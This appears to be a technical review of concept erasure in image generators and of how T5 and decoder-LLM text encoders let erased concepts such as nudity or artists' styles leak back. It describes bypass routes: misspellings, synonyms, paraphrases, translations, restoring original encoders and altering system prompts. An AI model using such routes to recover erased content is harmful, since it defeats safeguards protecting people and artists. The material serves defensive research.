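# Large language-model text encoders as an obstacle to concept erasure in image generators

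## How a generator reads a prompt, and what concept erasure changes

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Concept erasure means changing a trained generator so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a particular person's face. Researchers developed most erasure methods on early versions of Stable Diffusion, which turn the prompt into numbers with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match captions with images. Newer generators use larger language models instead. These respond to the meaning of a whole sentence, so an erased concept may reappear when a prompt describes it in words that the erasure didn't cover. The path a prompt takes through the generator determines how much of this is due to the language model and where one should intervene.

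### From prompt to picture

When Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, receives the prompt "a church at dusk in the style of Van Gogh", a tokeniser splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder, which comes from CLIP, turns these numbers into a list of vectors, one for each of its 77 positions. Each vector has 768 entries, so the rest of the generator receives a table of 77 by 768 numbers instead of the words. The encoder computes the vector for "Gogh" from that token and the ones before it, so the same token has a different vector when it follows different words. Such a vector is usually called a contextual embedding.

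The image backbone then makes the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the backbone is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and builds it up again. It works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and it starts from random noise. At each of some dozens of steps it predicts which part of the current latent is noise, and the program takes some of that part away. It makes this prediction twice, once with the prompt's vectors and once with the vectors of an empty prompt, and the program combines the two:

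guided prediction = f(empty) + α · (f(prompt) − f(empty))

Here f is the backbone's prediction and α, the guidance scale, is a number above 1. The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution, which α amplifies. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels.

Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In such a layer every patch of the latent has a query vector, and every token vector, after multiplication by two learned matrices, supplies a key and a value. The layer compares the patch's query with each key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and hands the patch the weighted mix of values:

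output = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose a patch's final scores are 2 for "church" and 0 for "dusk", and the prompt has no other tokens. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the patch takes in mostly "church". Every layer reads the same table of token vectors at every step.

This makes cross-attention an obvious place to look for the link between a word and its picture. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar images of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car when the word was present, while self-attention, in which patches exchange information, contributed to the car's features in both cases. So part of what a U-Net can draw does not depend on the word.

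Most newer backbones are transformers, and they usually take in text by joint attention. The program puts the text tokens and the image patches into one sequence, and all of them supply queries, keys and values. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, write this for FLUX as

Q = concat(Q_text, Q_image), K = concat(K_text, K_image), W = softmax(Q · K)

(The formula omits the scaling factor.) The part of the matrix W that pairs image queries with text keys plays the role that cross-attention played in the U-Net. But text tokens now also attend to image patches and to each other, so their vectors change from layer to layer. Dual-stream blocks use separate weights for text and image tokens, while single-stream blocks use the same weights for both.

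Fan and colleagues tried the simplest possible erasure on this matrix, setting the columns for the concept's token to zero. The concept disappeared with plain prompts. It returned when they misspelt "soccer" as "soccerrs" or "Nike" as "Nikke", because the misspelling changed the tokens and the backbone still drew the concept.

Designers had their own reasons for changing the backbone. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained three variants of one transformer at low resolution. The dual-stream variant scored 86.8 on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow long prompts, while the cross-attention variant scored 84.7. The dual-stream variant also did better at rendering long passages of text, scoring 0.44 against 0.21.

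### Which generator uses which encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a single CLIP text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three, according to Stability AI's reference code, *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024): OpenAI's CLIP-L/14, the larger OpenCLIP bigG, and T5-XXL, the largest of a family of Google models trained only on text. Stability AI used all three as pretrained models and did not train them further, according to its model card for *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*.

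FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, gets its token vectors from T5-XXL. Fan and colleagues give the size of the T5 table as 256 by 4,096, about eighteen times as many numbers as CLIP's. FLUX.1 also uses CLIP, but only for a pooled vector, which represents the whole prompt. The generator adds this vector to the signal that indicates to each layer how far the denoising has progressed. An edit that changes only the T5 vectors leaves the pooled vector intact, so some information about the concept can still reach the generator, though a single vector can carry only a coarse idea of the prompt.

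The newest type of text encoder is the decoder LLM, the kind of language model behind chatbots, whose internal states serve as the prompt's vectors. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both text and images, receives the user's prompt after a fixed instruction to describe an image by its colours, quantities, shapes, textures and spatial relations. The hidden states of its last layer represent the prompt. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) reports that the program removes the first 34 positions, which belong to the instruction, before passing the rest to the backbone. The instruction still affects the prompt's vectors, because a decoder computes each state from all the text up to that point. The Qwen Team chose this model over a text-only one because its language and image representations were already aligned.

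*Z-Image* (2025) uses Qwen3-4B, a text-only model that its developers chose because it is small and handles both Chinese and English. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) pairs the backbone with Mistral-3, a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model that the company credits with supplying "real world knowledge and contextual understanding". The small version of FLUX.2, klein, uses Qwen3-4B instead. Zeng and colleagues also count Lumina-Image 2.0 among the generators with a decoder LLM.

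*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator that uses Qwen3-VL as its text encoder. A second language model, the "prompt enhancer", first rewrites a short request into a long, detailed one, and is trained to fill in what users leave out. The text that reaches the encoder can therefore spell out things the user only hinted at, including a concept that was meant to be erased from the generator.

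| Generator | What encodes the prompt | How the text enters the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) | CLIP | Cross-attention in a U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | Two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL | Joint attention, dual-stream |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | T5-XXL, plus a pooled CLIP vector | Joint attention, dual-stream and single-stream blocks |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | Joint attention, dual-stream |
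| Z-Image (2025) | Qwen3-4B | Joint attention, single-stream |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | Mistral-3 (24 billion parameters); Qwen3-4B in klein | Joint attention |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) | Qwen3-VL | Joint attention |

The developers of Z-Image and both Qwen-Image models froze the language-model encoder while they trained the backbone, so the encoder still had whatever it had learned from text about painters, celebrities or anatomy when the generator was released.

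Good generators do not necessarily need a decoder LLM. Zeng and colleagues compared text encoders on the same small backbone. T5Gemma, a modern relative of T5, gave the best results overall, ahead of Qwen3, Qwen3-VL and a recent CLIP-style model, and larger encoders did not reliably beat smaller ones. They tested at 256 pixels on a shortened training schedule, so the results do not show which encoder is best for a product the size of FLUX.2. The results do suggest that T5-style and decoder encoders will coexist for a while, and that an erasure method that handles only one will not be enough.

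### What concept erasure changes

Interest in erasure comes from the weaknesses of other ways to keep a generator from drawing something. Developers can filter the generator's output. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter, but its code and weights were public, so users could switch the filter off. Developers can also remove the offending images from the training data and train again. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests. A nudity detector flagged 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The other common worry is style, because generators imitate living artists on request, and several artists have sued.

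Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the goal of erasure as preventing the generator from returning an image typical of a concept when the prompt includes that concept. This definition is narrower than what people want from erasure, because it does not cover prompts that lead to the concept without including it. Leakage is the appearance of an erased concept in response to such a prompt.

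Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, is the ancestor of much later work and shows the logic well. They begin with a statement about probabilities. The new generator should produce an image x with the old generator's probability, divided by the probability that x shows the concept, raised to a power η:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(concept | x)^η

Images that clearly show the concept become rare, and a larger η makes them rarer. A diffusion backbone's noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log-probability. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule expresses the result in two predictions that the old backbone can already make:

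target = f(empty) − η · (f(concept) − f(empty))

A real prediction is a large array, but the same arithmetic applies to each entry. Suppose f(empty) = 1 and f(concept) = 3, so the concept's name raises the prediction by 2. With η = 1 the target is 1 − 1 · (3 − 1) = −1, so the name now lowers the prediction by 2. With η = 3 the target is −5. Guidance widens the gap between the original and edited generators. At a scale of 7.5, the original would use 1 + 7.5 · 2 = 16, while the one edited with η = 1 would use 1 + 7.5 · (−2) = −14, provided its prediction for the empty prompt is still 1.

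A frozen copy of the backbone computes the target, and a second copy learns to output that target when given the concept's name. The second copy also generates the noisy latents for both copies, so training needs no images. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates, each on a single example. For generators like FLUX.1, whose backbone predicts a velocity (a direction from noise to image) instead of noise, Fan and colleagues use the same formula with velocities.

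Other methods pull the concept towards an anchor, a harmless substitute, rather than pushing the model away from the concept. Given "Van Gogh", for example, the edited backbone predicts what the original would have predicted for "artist".

In either case, the concept enters training as the vectors that the text encoder produces for one name or a handful of prompts. The formula does not include the phrase "the Dutch painter of *The Starry Night*", so whether that phrase also loses its effect depends on how close its vectors are to those of the name and how far the change to the weights spreads beyond the vectors used in training.

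Gandikota and colleagues could partly control how far an erasure spread by choosing which weights to train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and it removed Van Gogh's style mainly where the prompt named him. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, also stripped elements of his style from pictures in other painters' styles. This wider effect is a fault when erasing one artist, but it helps when erasing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nudity never mention it. The group's first ESD-u model cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134. FLUX.1 does not offer the same choice because, as Fan and colleagues point out, it has no separate cross-attention layers.

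ESD edits the weights of the backbone. One can also retrain the text encoder, such as CLIP, until its vectors for a forbidden prompt resemble those for a safe one. Kim and Qi see an advantage in this approach because the edited encoder also works in any other generator built on the same CLIP. But users can also undo the edit by replacing the encoder. Stability AI's repository notes that all three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 are public models, so anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can put the original encoder back.

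The third option leaves all weights alone and alters the prompt's vectors at generation time, for example by removing the component that points towards the concept before the backbone receives them. This is quick and reversible, so a user who has the weights can also skip it. Kim and Qi group it with two other methods that work at generation time, changing the guidance formula and having a language model rewrite the prompt.

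Kim and Qi list a family of attacks that recover erased concepts from edited generators, several of them through the prompt alone. Gandikota and colleagues were therefore too confident when they wrote that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights. They saw this permanence as the main advantage of changing the backbone.

### How researchers measure erasure

The attack success rate, one of three measures that recur in this literature, is the share of prompts chosen to elicit the erased concept that still produce it. A classifier or detector judges whether the concept appears. A lower rate is better for the defender. Kim and Qi call the same quantity the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because lower is still better. The rate doesn't cover wordings the testers did not think of, and it includes any mistakes the classifier or detector makes.

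The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower value means a closer match. Its calculation doesn't use the prompts, so a generator could still score well if its images looked realistic but didn't match their prompts.

The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the image and the prompt. It reflects whether an image is broadly on topic, but it can stay level while the generator loses abilities that users would notice.

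The ESD experiments show that both FID and CLIP score can fail to reflect damage to a model's images of ordinary objects. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at several strengths (η), then prompted each edited model for objects such as golf balls and petrol pumps. At η = 1, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, but a classifier's accuracy in recognising the objects dropped by 7%. At η = 3, the CLIP score hardly changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1586, but accuracy dropped by 14%. Real photographs had a CLIP score of 0.1561, lower than that of every generator in the test.

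## How CLIP, T5 and decoder language models represent a concept

Erasure methods start from the vectors that the text encoder produces for a concept. CLIP, T5 and decoder LLMs produce different vectors for the same prompt because they differ in their training task, the amount of text they were trained on, and which words can influence each other.

### What the encoders learned from

OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and their captions. One network turns the caption into a vector and another does the same for the picture. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the caption and picture match, and further apart when they don't. A word therefore affects the caption's vector mainly if it helps to pick out the right picture. "Nude" helps much more than "not", since few captions list what a picture lacks.

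T5 learns during training to restore short spans cut from a passage of text. An encoder processes the damaged passage and a decoder writes the missing words. Image generators use only the encoder. To fill the gap in "a woman in a ___ among tall pines", the model needs information from both sides, so training favours vectors that combine the two.

A decoder LLM, such as Qwen3 or Mistral-7B, learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. It has no separate encoder, so an image generator uses the vectors that the network computes internally as it processes the prompt.

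The three also differ greatly in size. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) lists 354 million parameters for the text encoder of CLIP ViT-H/14, which is a larger CLIP model than the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The T5-XXL encoder has 4.7 billion, and the LLMs tested in the study have up to 9 billion.

Language models have also learned from far more text than CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's generator Imagen, gave this as a reason to try them, and added that the text covers a wider range of language than captions do. On a set of difficult prompts, human raters preferred the pictures Imagen made with T5-XXL to those it made with CLIP, but the two encoders did about equally well on simple captions.

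The extra text gives a language model links that captions rarely supply, for example between Van Gogh's name, his biography and the titles of his paintings. Not all of this information reaches the image. In *GRAN-TED*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave encoders a detailed caption and four statements, only one of which was true of the caption. A small added network condensed each text into a single vector, and they checked whether the caption's vector was closest to that of the true statement. Guessing would score about 25%. UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5-XXL, scored 44.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 53.6%.

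The same two models both scored about 98% when they answered questions about the captions in words. A model answering a question uses the states of every layer and writes its answer word by word, while an image backbone receives one fixed set of vectors. An LLM may answer "Van Gogh" when someone asks who painted *The Starry Night* and still produce vectors that contain little information about him when a prompt mentions the painting.

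### Where in the prompt the concept sits

In all of these encoders, attention mixes information between positions. CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, which stops each position from receiving information from later ones. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) gives the example of the prompt "a cat and a dog", where the vector for "dog" receives information about the cat but the vector for "cat" receives none about the dog. Decoder LLMs have the same kind of mask, and T5's encoder has none.

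CLIP's vectors for "woman" and "forest" are identical in the prompts "a woman in a forest" and "a woman in a forest, nude", because "nude" comes after both words. Both vectors change if the prompt is "a nude woman in a forest". T5's vectors for the two words change wherever "nude" appears.

| Encoder | Positions that can contain the concept in "a woman in a forest, nude" | Positions that can contain it in "a nude woman in a forest" |
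|---|---|---|
| CLIP | "nude", the end marker and the padding after it | "nude" and everything after it |
| T5 | All | All |
| Decoder LLM | "nude" and any fixed text that follows the prompt | "nude" and everything after it |

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that if an erasure changes only the vector at the word "nude", the backbone can still pick up the concept from the other positions. They also point out that a sentence can define a concept without any single token that stands for it. Their method, *TEA*, retrains the text encoder, and the edited encoder was easier to attack when they trained it only on the concept's tokens, which supports the first point.

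Information does not reach every place the table shows it can go. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured where it does go, mainly on a version of FLUX.1 whose token vectors come from T5. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of one token and replaced all others with the vectors of padding. The backbone then generated an image from these vectors, and a vision-language model judged whether the image showed the thing in question. They did this for 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives from about a thousand prompts.

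For 89% of these items, at least one token could produce the whole item on its own, and usually only one or two could. T5's tokeniser splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican by itself. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", "Gate" was enough. When Kaplan and colleagues masked all the tokens that failed this test, 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did, and the failure rate among all prompts fell from 16.5% to 13%.

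Information had moved from one item to another in 11% of 15,950 pairs of items. For example, a lake appeared in a picture drawn from "reflection" alone. In "a green dog", however, the picture drawn from the vector for "dog" showed no green. Information moved forwards and backwards in the sentence about equally often (835 and 823 cases), which fits T5's unmasked attention. Ambiguous words often caused trouble. In a prompt about bats flying around a baseball stadium, "bats" turned into baseball bats.

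Kaplan and colleagues' evidence suggests that most of a named thing's meaning stays in its own tokens, though nobody can tell from the spelling which token will hold it. The common description of T5 as an encoder that spreads meaning over the sentence is therefore too strong for things that the prompt names outright. Two limits of the test leave room for Farashah and colleagues' concern. A trace of "nude" in the vector for "forest" could be too faint to produce a nude figure by itself but still help produce one when the backbone combines it with similar traces at other positions. The test also covered items that have words of their own, so it provides little evidence about a concept that arises only from several ordinary words together.

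### The nearest-word tests

Several erasure methods need to find words close to the concept, either to erase them too or to protect them. With CLIP, one can compare the vector for "nude" with the vector for every word in the vocabulary and take the closest. Fan and colleagues tried this with T5, ranking the more than 30,000 entries in its vocabulary by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The three nearest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Three chatbots asked for synonyms replied with words such as "naked", "unclothed" and "bare". *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 entries, using an averaged "nudity" direction from 50 pairs of prompts instead of a single word. The results were "nudes", "nude", "naked", "topless" and "shirtless".

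Fan and colleagues conclude that T5's word-level vectors are not a reliable measure of similarity in meaning, and the test supports that. But the test does not show that T5 represents nudity poorly. T5 learned from passages, so a lone word is an unusual input for it, and its training did not reward placing isolated synonyms close together. CLIP's training did, because "naked" and "nude" occur with similar pictures.

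Evidence from whole sentences suggests the opposite. In Kaplan and colleagues' work, the backbone drew a pelican from a single T5 vector taken from a full prompt. The backbone has learned from millions of captioned images what to draw for each region of T5's space, and it can draw the same thing for two regions that lie far apart. This makes erasure harder than if similar concepts always lay close together, because "naked" still produces the concept and a search around "nude" doesn't find it.

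### Eighteen times as many numbers

A second obstacle to such searches is the size of T5's output. The factor of about eighteen between FLUX.1's T5 table and CLIP's comes from this calculation:

T5: 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 numbers

CLIP: 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers

The ratio is 17.7, because there are 3.3 times as many positions and each vector is 5.3 times as long. The text encoder of FLUX.1 [dev] accepts up to 512 tokens, according to *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026). At that length the ratio doubles to about 35.

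Fan and colleagues argue that this makes one family of methods impractical. Their example is EAP, an erasure method for early Stable Diffusion that searches during training for the words whose pictures the erasure would damage most and protects them. If such a method stored the full table for every word in the vocabulary at two bytes per number, it would need about 6 gigabytes for CLIP and about 67 for T5, although T5 has the smaller vocabulary.

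Storage alone does not rule out a search for nearby words. A single word fills only one or a few positions, so the program could discard the padding and would then face only the factor of 5.3. The full computational load returns when the search has to run the words through the backbone and adjust them step by step. Every step then involves the whole table, and also T5's 4.7 billion parameters if the program optimises the prompt's tokens. Even a search that needed little compute would return words like "deer". Fan and colleagues therefore abandoned T5's geometry, and instead take synonyms from a language-processing toolkit and have GPT-4o propose unrelated concepts to protect.

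### How the states of a decoder LLM become a prompt representation

Because a decoder LLM isn't designed to supply vectors to another network, the designers of an image generator have to choose which of its vectors to use and what text to put around the prompt. Both choices affect what a concept-erasure method has to handle.

In "a woman in a forest, nude", an LLM's vector for "woman" contains nothing about nudity because the causal mask blocks attention to later words, as in CLIP. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding* (2024) treats this as a positional bias that harms image generation, and corrects it with a refiner, a small module that processes the LLM's vectors with unmasked attention. After the refiner, every position can contain the concept, as with T5. *Semantic Routing* (2026) reports that designers rely on such modules less now that language models are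 better. Even without a refiner, generators with joint attention mix the text positions in both directions inside the backbone, so the causal mask determines only which positions contain the concept when the vectors enter the backbone.

An LLM computes a new vector for each token at each of its layers, typically several dozen, so the designers of an image generator have to choose which layers to take vectors from. Wang and colleagues tested this choice by training 27 generators with 12 text encoders on the same 46 million image-caption pairs. They used the U-Net design of Stable Diffusion 2 throughout and changed only the text encoder or the way they extracted its vectors. GPT-4o then scored how well the pictures matched 1,600 demanding prompts, from 0 to 1.

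| Encoder | Vectors used | All prompts | Prompts with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Last layer | 0.622 | 0.480 |
| T5-XXL | Last layer | 0.741 | 0.599 |
| T5-XXL | Normalised average of all layers | 0.747 | 0.617 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 15 | 0.725 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-7B | Second-to-last layer | 0.710 | 0.582 |
| Mistral-7B | Last layer | 0.675 | 0.524 |
| Mistral-7B | Normalised average of all layers | 0.769 | 0.630 |

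Mistral's last layer did worse than both its own middle layer and T5's last layer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training task. Mistral's last layer is used to predict the next token, so its vectors mainly reflect what comes next, while the middle layers contain more of the meaning of the text so far. T5's last layer is not used this way, and averaging T5's layers made almost no difference.

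Wang and colleagues do not discuss what this explanation implies for erasure. In the prompt "in the style of Vincent van Gogh", the last-layer vector at "van" should already encode a strong prediction of "Gogh". A method that changes only the vector at "Gogh" may leave that prediction intact.

Image generators have not followed these results closely. *Semantic Routing* describes a single layer, mostly the second-to-last, as the standard choice, and Qwen-Image uses the last. In *GRAN-TED*, neither of these layers was consistently better than the other, and the normalised average beat both for nearly all the models. The studies agree on averaging but not on whether LLMs beat T5. In the generators that Li, Yang and colleagues trained, Qwen3-8B's last layer scored 72.4 on the prompt collection that Wang and colleagues also used, while UMT5-XXL scored 54.7. Zeng and colleagues found that the modern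 T5Gemma did better than Qwen3. The three groups used different backbones and different members of each model family, which may explain much of the disagreement. All of them measured how well pictures follow prompts, not how easily an erased concept returns.

**The chat template.** Chat models learn from dialogues with markers that show who is speaking, so generators such as Qwen-Image put the prompt into the same format. The same five template tokens follow every prompt, including a marker that closes the user's turn, and the backbone receives their vectors too. Because these tokens come last, they can attend to the whole prompt under the causal mask.

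In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that template tokens contain very little information about the prompt at the encoder's output. When they combined the word vectors of one prompt with the template vectors of another, the picture still showed the first prompt. They also averaged the template vectors of 100 prompts and used the average in 40 other prompts. Most of the pictures hardly changed (the median similarity was 0.99), though a few changed considerably.

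The same template tokens were important inside the backbone. On 553 short prompts, these five tokens received 19% of the image patches' attention, while the words of the prompt received only 4.6%. On prompts ten times as long, the words together received more attention than the template, but each template token still received about seven times as much as each word.

Li, Li and colleagues traced how this happens by intervening on separate layers. In the first block of the backbone, content passes from the words to the image patches, and in the second, the object's identity passes from the patches to the template tokens. Later blocks rely mainly on the template tokens to maintain that identity, and most attention heads that concentrate on the words have little effect. Removing a quarter of all heads, chosen for their attention to the words, during the late denoising steps lowered accuracy on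 a test of simple compositions by only 1.4 points.

In Qwen-Image, an object's identity soon appears in the template tokens, which contain no words from the prompt, and the encoder didn't put it there. Suppressing attention to the word "nude" in the later blocks would probably come too late to erase the concept, because the template tokens would already hold it. Li, Li and colleagues worked with unedited generators, so this prediction is an inference.

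Qwen-Image places an instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's words, and this influences the prompt's vectors. Other generators with LLM encoders use one too.

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied how such instructions affect pictures of people. They gave eight generators 1,024 prompts built around occupations, such as "a botanist", and measured how unevenly the pictures were distributed over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance when the prompt didn't specify them. The four generators with LLM-based encoders produced more skewed pictures than the four without, and Qwen-Image's were the most skewed. The generators also differ in training data and backbone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

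A second test comes closer because it keeps the model fixed and removes only the system prompt. Without the prompt, the vectors for neutral occupations had weaker associations with gender, and the model's own decoder produced far fewer gendered words when turning them back into text. With the prompt, the demographic details in the decoded text matched those in the generated images 64% of the time.

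The direct effect on pictures was smaller. Park and colleagues measured the average similarity between Qwen-Image's pictures for the same prompt, where a lower number means more variety. It was 0.911 with the default instruction and 0.908 with none. It fell to 0.892 when the language model wrote a new instruction for each prompt, aimed at avoiding stereotypes. Accuracy on simple compositions stayed almost the same, at 0.874 against 0.877.

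Demographic skew differs from erasure, but the same mechanism applies to both. The vectors for "a woman in a forest, nude" depend on the instruction as well as the prompt. Someone who records these vectors under the default instruction in order to erase nudity captures only one version of them, and anyone who runs an open generator can change the instruction without changing the weights. The vectors can also include details that the user didn't write but the language model associates with the request, and an erased concept could be among them.

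OpenAI trained CLIP mostly on English captions. The developers of AltCLIP, one of the encoders in *GRAN-TED*, had to replace CLIP's text encoder to make it work in more languages. The Qwen models learned from text in many languages. Li, Li and colleagues ran 1,000 Chinese prompts through Qwen-Image and found nearly the same pattern of attention to the template tokens as with English prompts, which suggests that the later blocks process a request in much the same way whatever its language. But the Chinese word for "nude" has its own tokens and vectors, so someone who lists only English words for erasure doesn't train on them.

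### A prediction for erasure methods

An erasure tied to particular words, or to their positions, should work on prompts that use those words but leave the concept reachable by other routes. The number of routes should depend on the encoder. With CLIP, they are the positions after the word and its near-synonyms, most of which a vocabulary search can find. With T5, they include every position in the sentence and synonyms that such a search does not find. A decoder LLM adds other languages, the instruction around the prompt and the template tokens.

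Kaplan and colleagues found that one or two tokens hold most of the meaning of a plainly named object in a T5 generator, so an erasure method that finds the right tokens could do well. Erasure should therefore fail mostly on prompts where the concept comes from several words together or from words missing from the method's list. If the encoder is responsible for these failures, the same method with the same list should also fail more often in a generator that uses T5 or a decoder LLM than in one that uses CLIP.

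## The same concept in other words: synonyms, paraphrases and translations

The simplest way to test whether an erasure works beyond the words it targeted is to reword the prompt while keeping its meaning. A synonym is another word for the concept, such as "naked" for "nude" or "plane" for "airplane". A paraphrase replaces the name with another phrase, such as "Parisian Iron Lady" for the Eiffel Tower, and a translation gives the name in another language. Prompts that describe a concept without referring to it are a separate category, but the distinction is not sharp, and some of the tests below include such prompts.

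The most important fact about a wording is whether the erasure method trained on it. ESD usually trains on a single prompt, so if that prompt is "nudity", then "naked" is an untrained wording. A method that trains on a list of 20 synonyms has 20 trained wordings. Low leakage on trained wordings shows only that the training worked, so measuring how far the edit spread requires testing untrained ones.

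### The Eiffel Tower test

The appendix to the first ESD paper contains an early test of this kind. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x, the variant that changes only the cross-attention layers, to erase five phrases that stand for the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". Given prompts that named the Eiffel Tower, such as "People biking towards the Eiffel Tower", the original Stable Diffusion drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, while the edited generators drew it in 38 on average.

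Only one of the five phrases, "Famous Tower in Paris", shares a word with "Eiffel Tower", so the edit must have spread to the others through what CLIP had learned about them. About half of the towers remained, so Gandikota and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that ESD responds to the underlying meaning and does not overfit to specific words. They also report no control, such as a generator with a landmark of another city erased, so some of the drop could be general damage to pictures of monuments.

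Someone who wants to erase the tower would start from its name and worry that paraphrases could still produce it. Gandikota and colleagues also ran this reverse experiment and report similar results, but give no numbers. Even so, paraphrases could still produce an erased concept in a generator whose only text encoder was CLIP, well before image generators adopted decoder LLMs.

### Why an edit reaches some wordings and not others

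The arithmetic of cross-attention explains why an edit carries over in part. Each layer multiplies every token vector v by a matrix W to get a key or a value. When training adjusts W by plain gradient descent, it can change W only along the token vectors in the training prompts. In the simplest case there is one such vector, u, of length 1, and the edit takes the form

W_new = W + d · uᵀ

where d is the shift that the edit gives to the output for u. Any other token vector v then produces

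W_new · v = W · v + (u · v) · d

If v also has length 1, then u · v is the cosine similarity between u and v. A synonym with a similarity of 0.8 receives 80% of the shift, and an unrelated word with a similarity of 0.1 receives 10%. Real edits don't follow these proportions exactly, because a prompt has many token vectors and ESD's optimiser rescales the updates. ESD-u, which does not edit cross-attention, works differently.

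The formula contains no term for meaning, so an edit affects whichever words have vectors close to the trained one. This closeness determines both whether synonyms still produce the erased concept and whether unrelated words are damaged. In CLIP, "nude" and "naked" lie close together, so erasing one helps erase the other. With T5, the nearest-word search for "nude" returned "deer" and not "naked". If vectors from whole prompts are arranged the same way, erasing "nude" from a T5 generator with this kind of edit would affect pictures of deer more than pictures prompted with "naked".

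### Synonyms and longer rewordings

Two groups have measured the effect on everyday objects with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both erased one class at a time from the ten in the CIFAR-10 image dataset, which include airplane, bird, cat and truck.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write 50 paraphrased prompts for each class. Each edited generator made 150 images from the prompt "A photo of" plus the class name and 150 from the paraphrases, and an object detector checked whether the object appeared. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) kept the short prompt but replaced the class name with three synonyms ("jet", "aircraft" and "plane" for "airplane"). It used CLIP to classify 200 images made with the class name and 200 made with the synonyms.

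The table gives the percentage of images that still showed the erased object, averaged over the ten classes. UCE and MACE both edit the cross-attention layers. UCE calculates the new matrices without step-by-step training, while MACE trains small add-on modules. Receler and SAFER are the two groups' own methods.

| Method | Name (Huang and colleagues) | Paraphrase (Huang and colleagues) | Name (Chen and colleagues) | Synonym (Chen and colleagues) |
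|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 96.1 | 87.9 | 98.6 | 83.6 |
| ESD | 17.1 | 39.9 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| UCE | 17.1 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 23.2 |
| MACE | not tested | not tested | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Receler | 14.9 | 17.6 | not tested | not tested |
| SAFER | not tested | not tested | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Rewording raised UCE's leakage in both tests. ESD's leakage more than doubled with paraphrases but did not rise with synonyms. Chen and colleagues write that ESD struggles to generalise across synonyms, but their averages don't support this. The original generator also drew the object less often from a synonym, so it is fairer to compare how often each edited model draws the object as a share of how often the original did. For ESD that share is about 19% with either the name or a synonym. For UCE it is 14% with the name and 28% with a synonym.

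The two tests probably disagree about ESD because their prompts differ so much. One of the paraphrases for "airplane" describes a black stealth bomber flying low above a desert at dusk. "Stealth bomber" is narrower than a synonym for "airplane", and "flying low" also suggests something that flies. A generator can fail on this prompt without failing on "aircraft". The paraphrase column therefore mixes synonyms, subtypes and description, which makes the synonym column the cleaner test. The groups also used different judges.

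The averages hide large differences between classes. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, rewording raised ESD's rate from 44.0% to 81.3% for automobiles and from 11.3% to 54.0% for birds, but only from 14.0% to 18.0% for cats. UCE's rate rose from 8.7% to 63.3% for birds but stayed at about 16% for cats. This may be because English has many names for types of car and species of bird that do not contain the words "automobile" or "bird". A test on cats alone would have made both methods look robust, so erasure tests should use concepts with many names.

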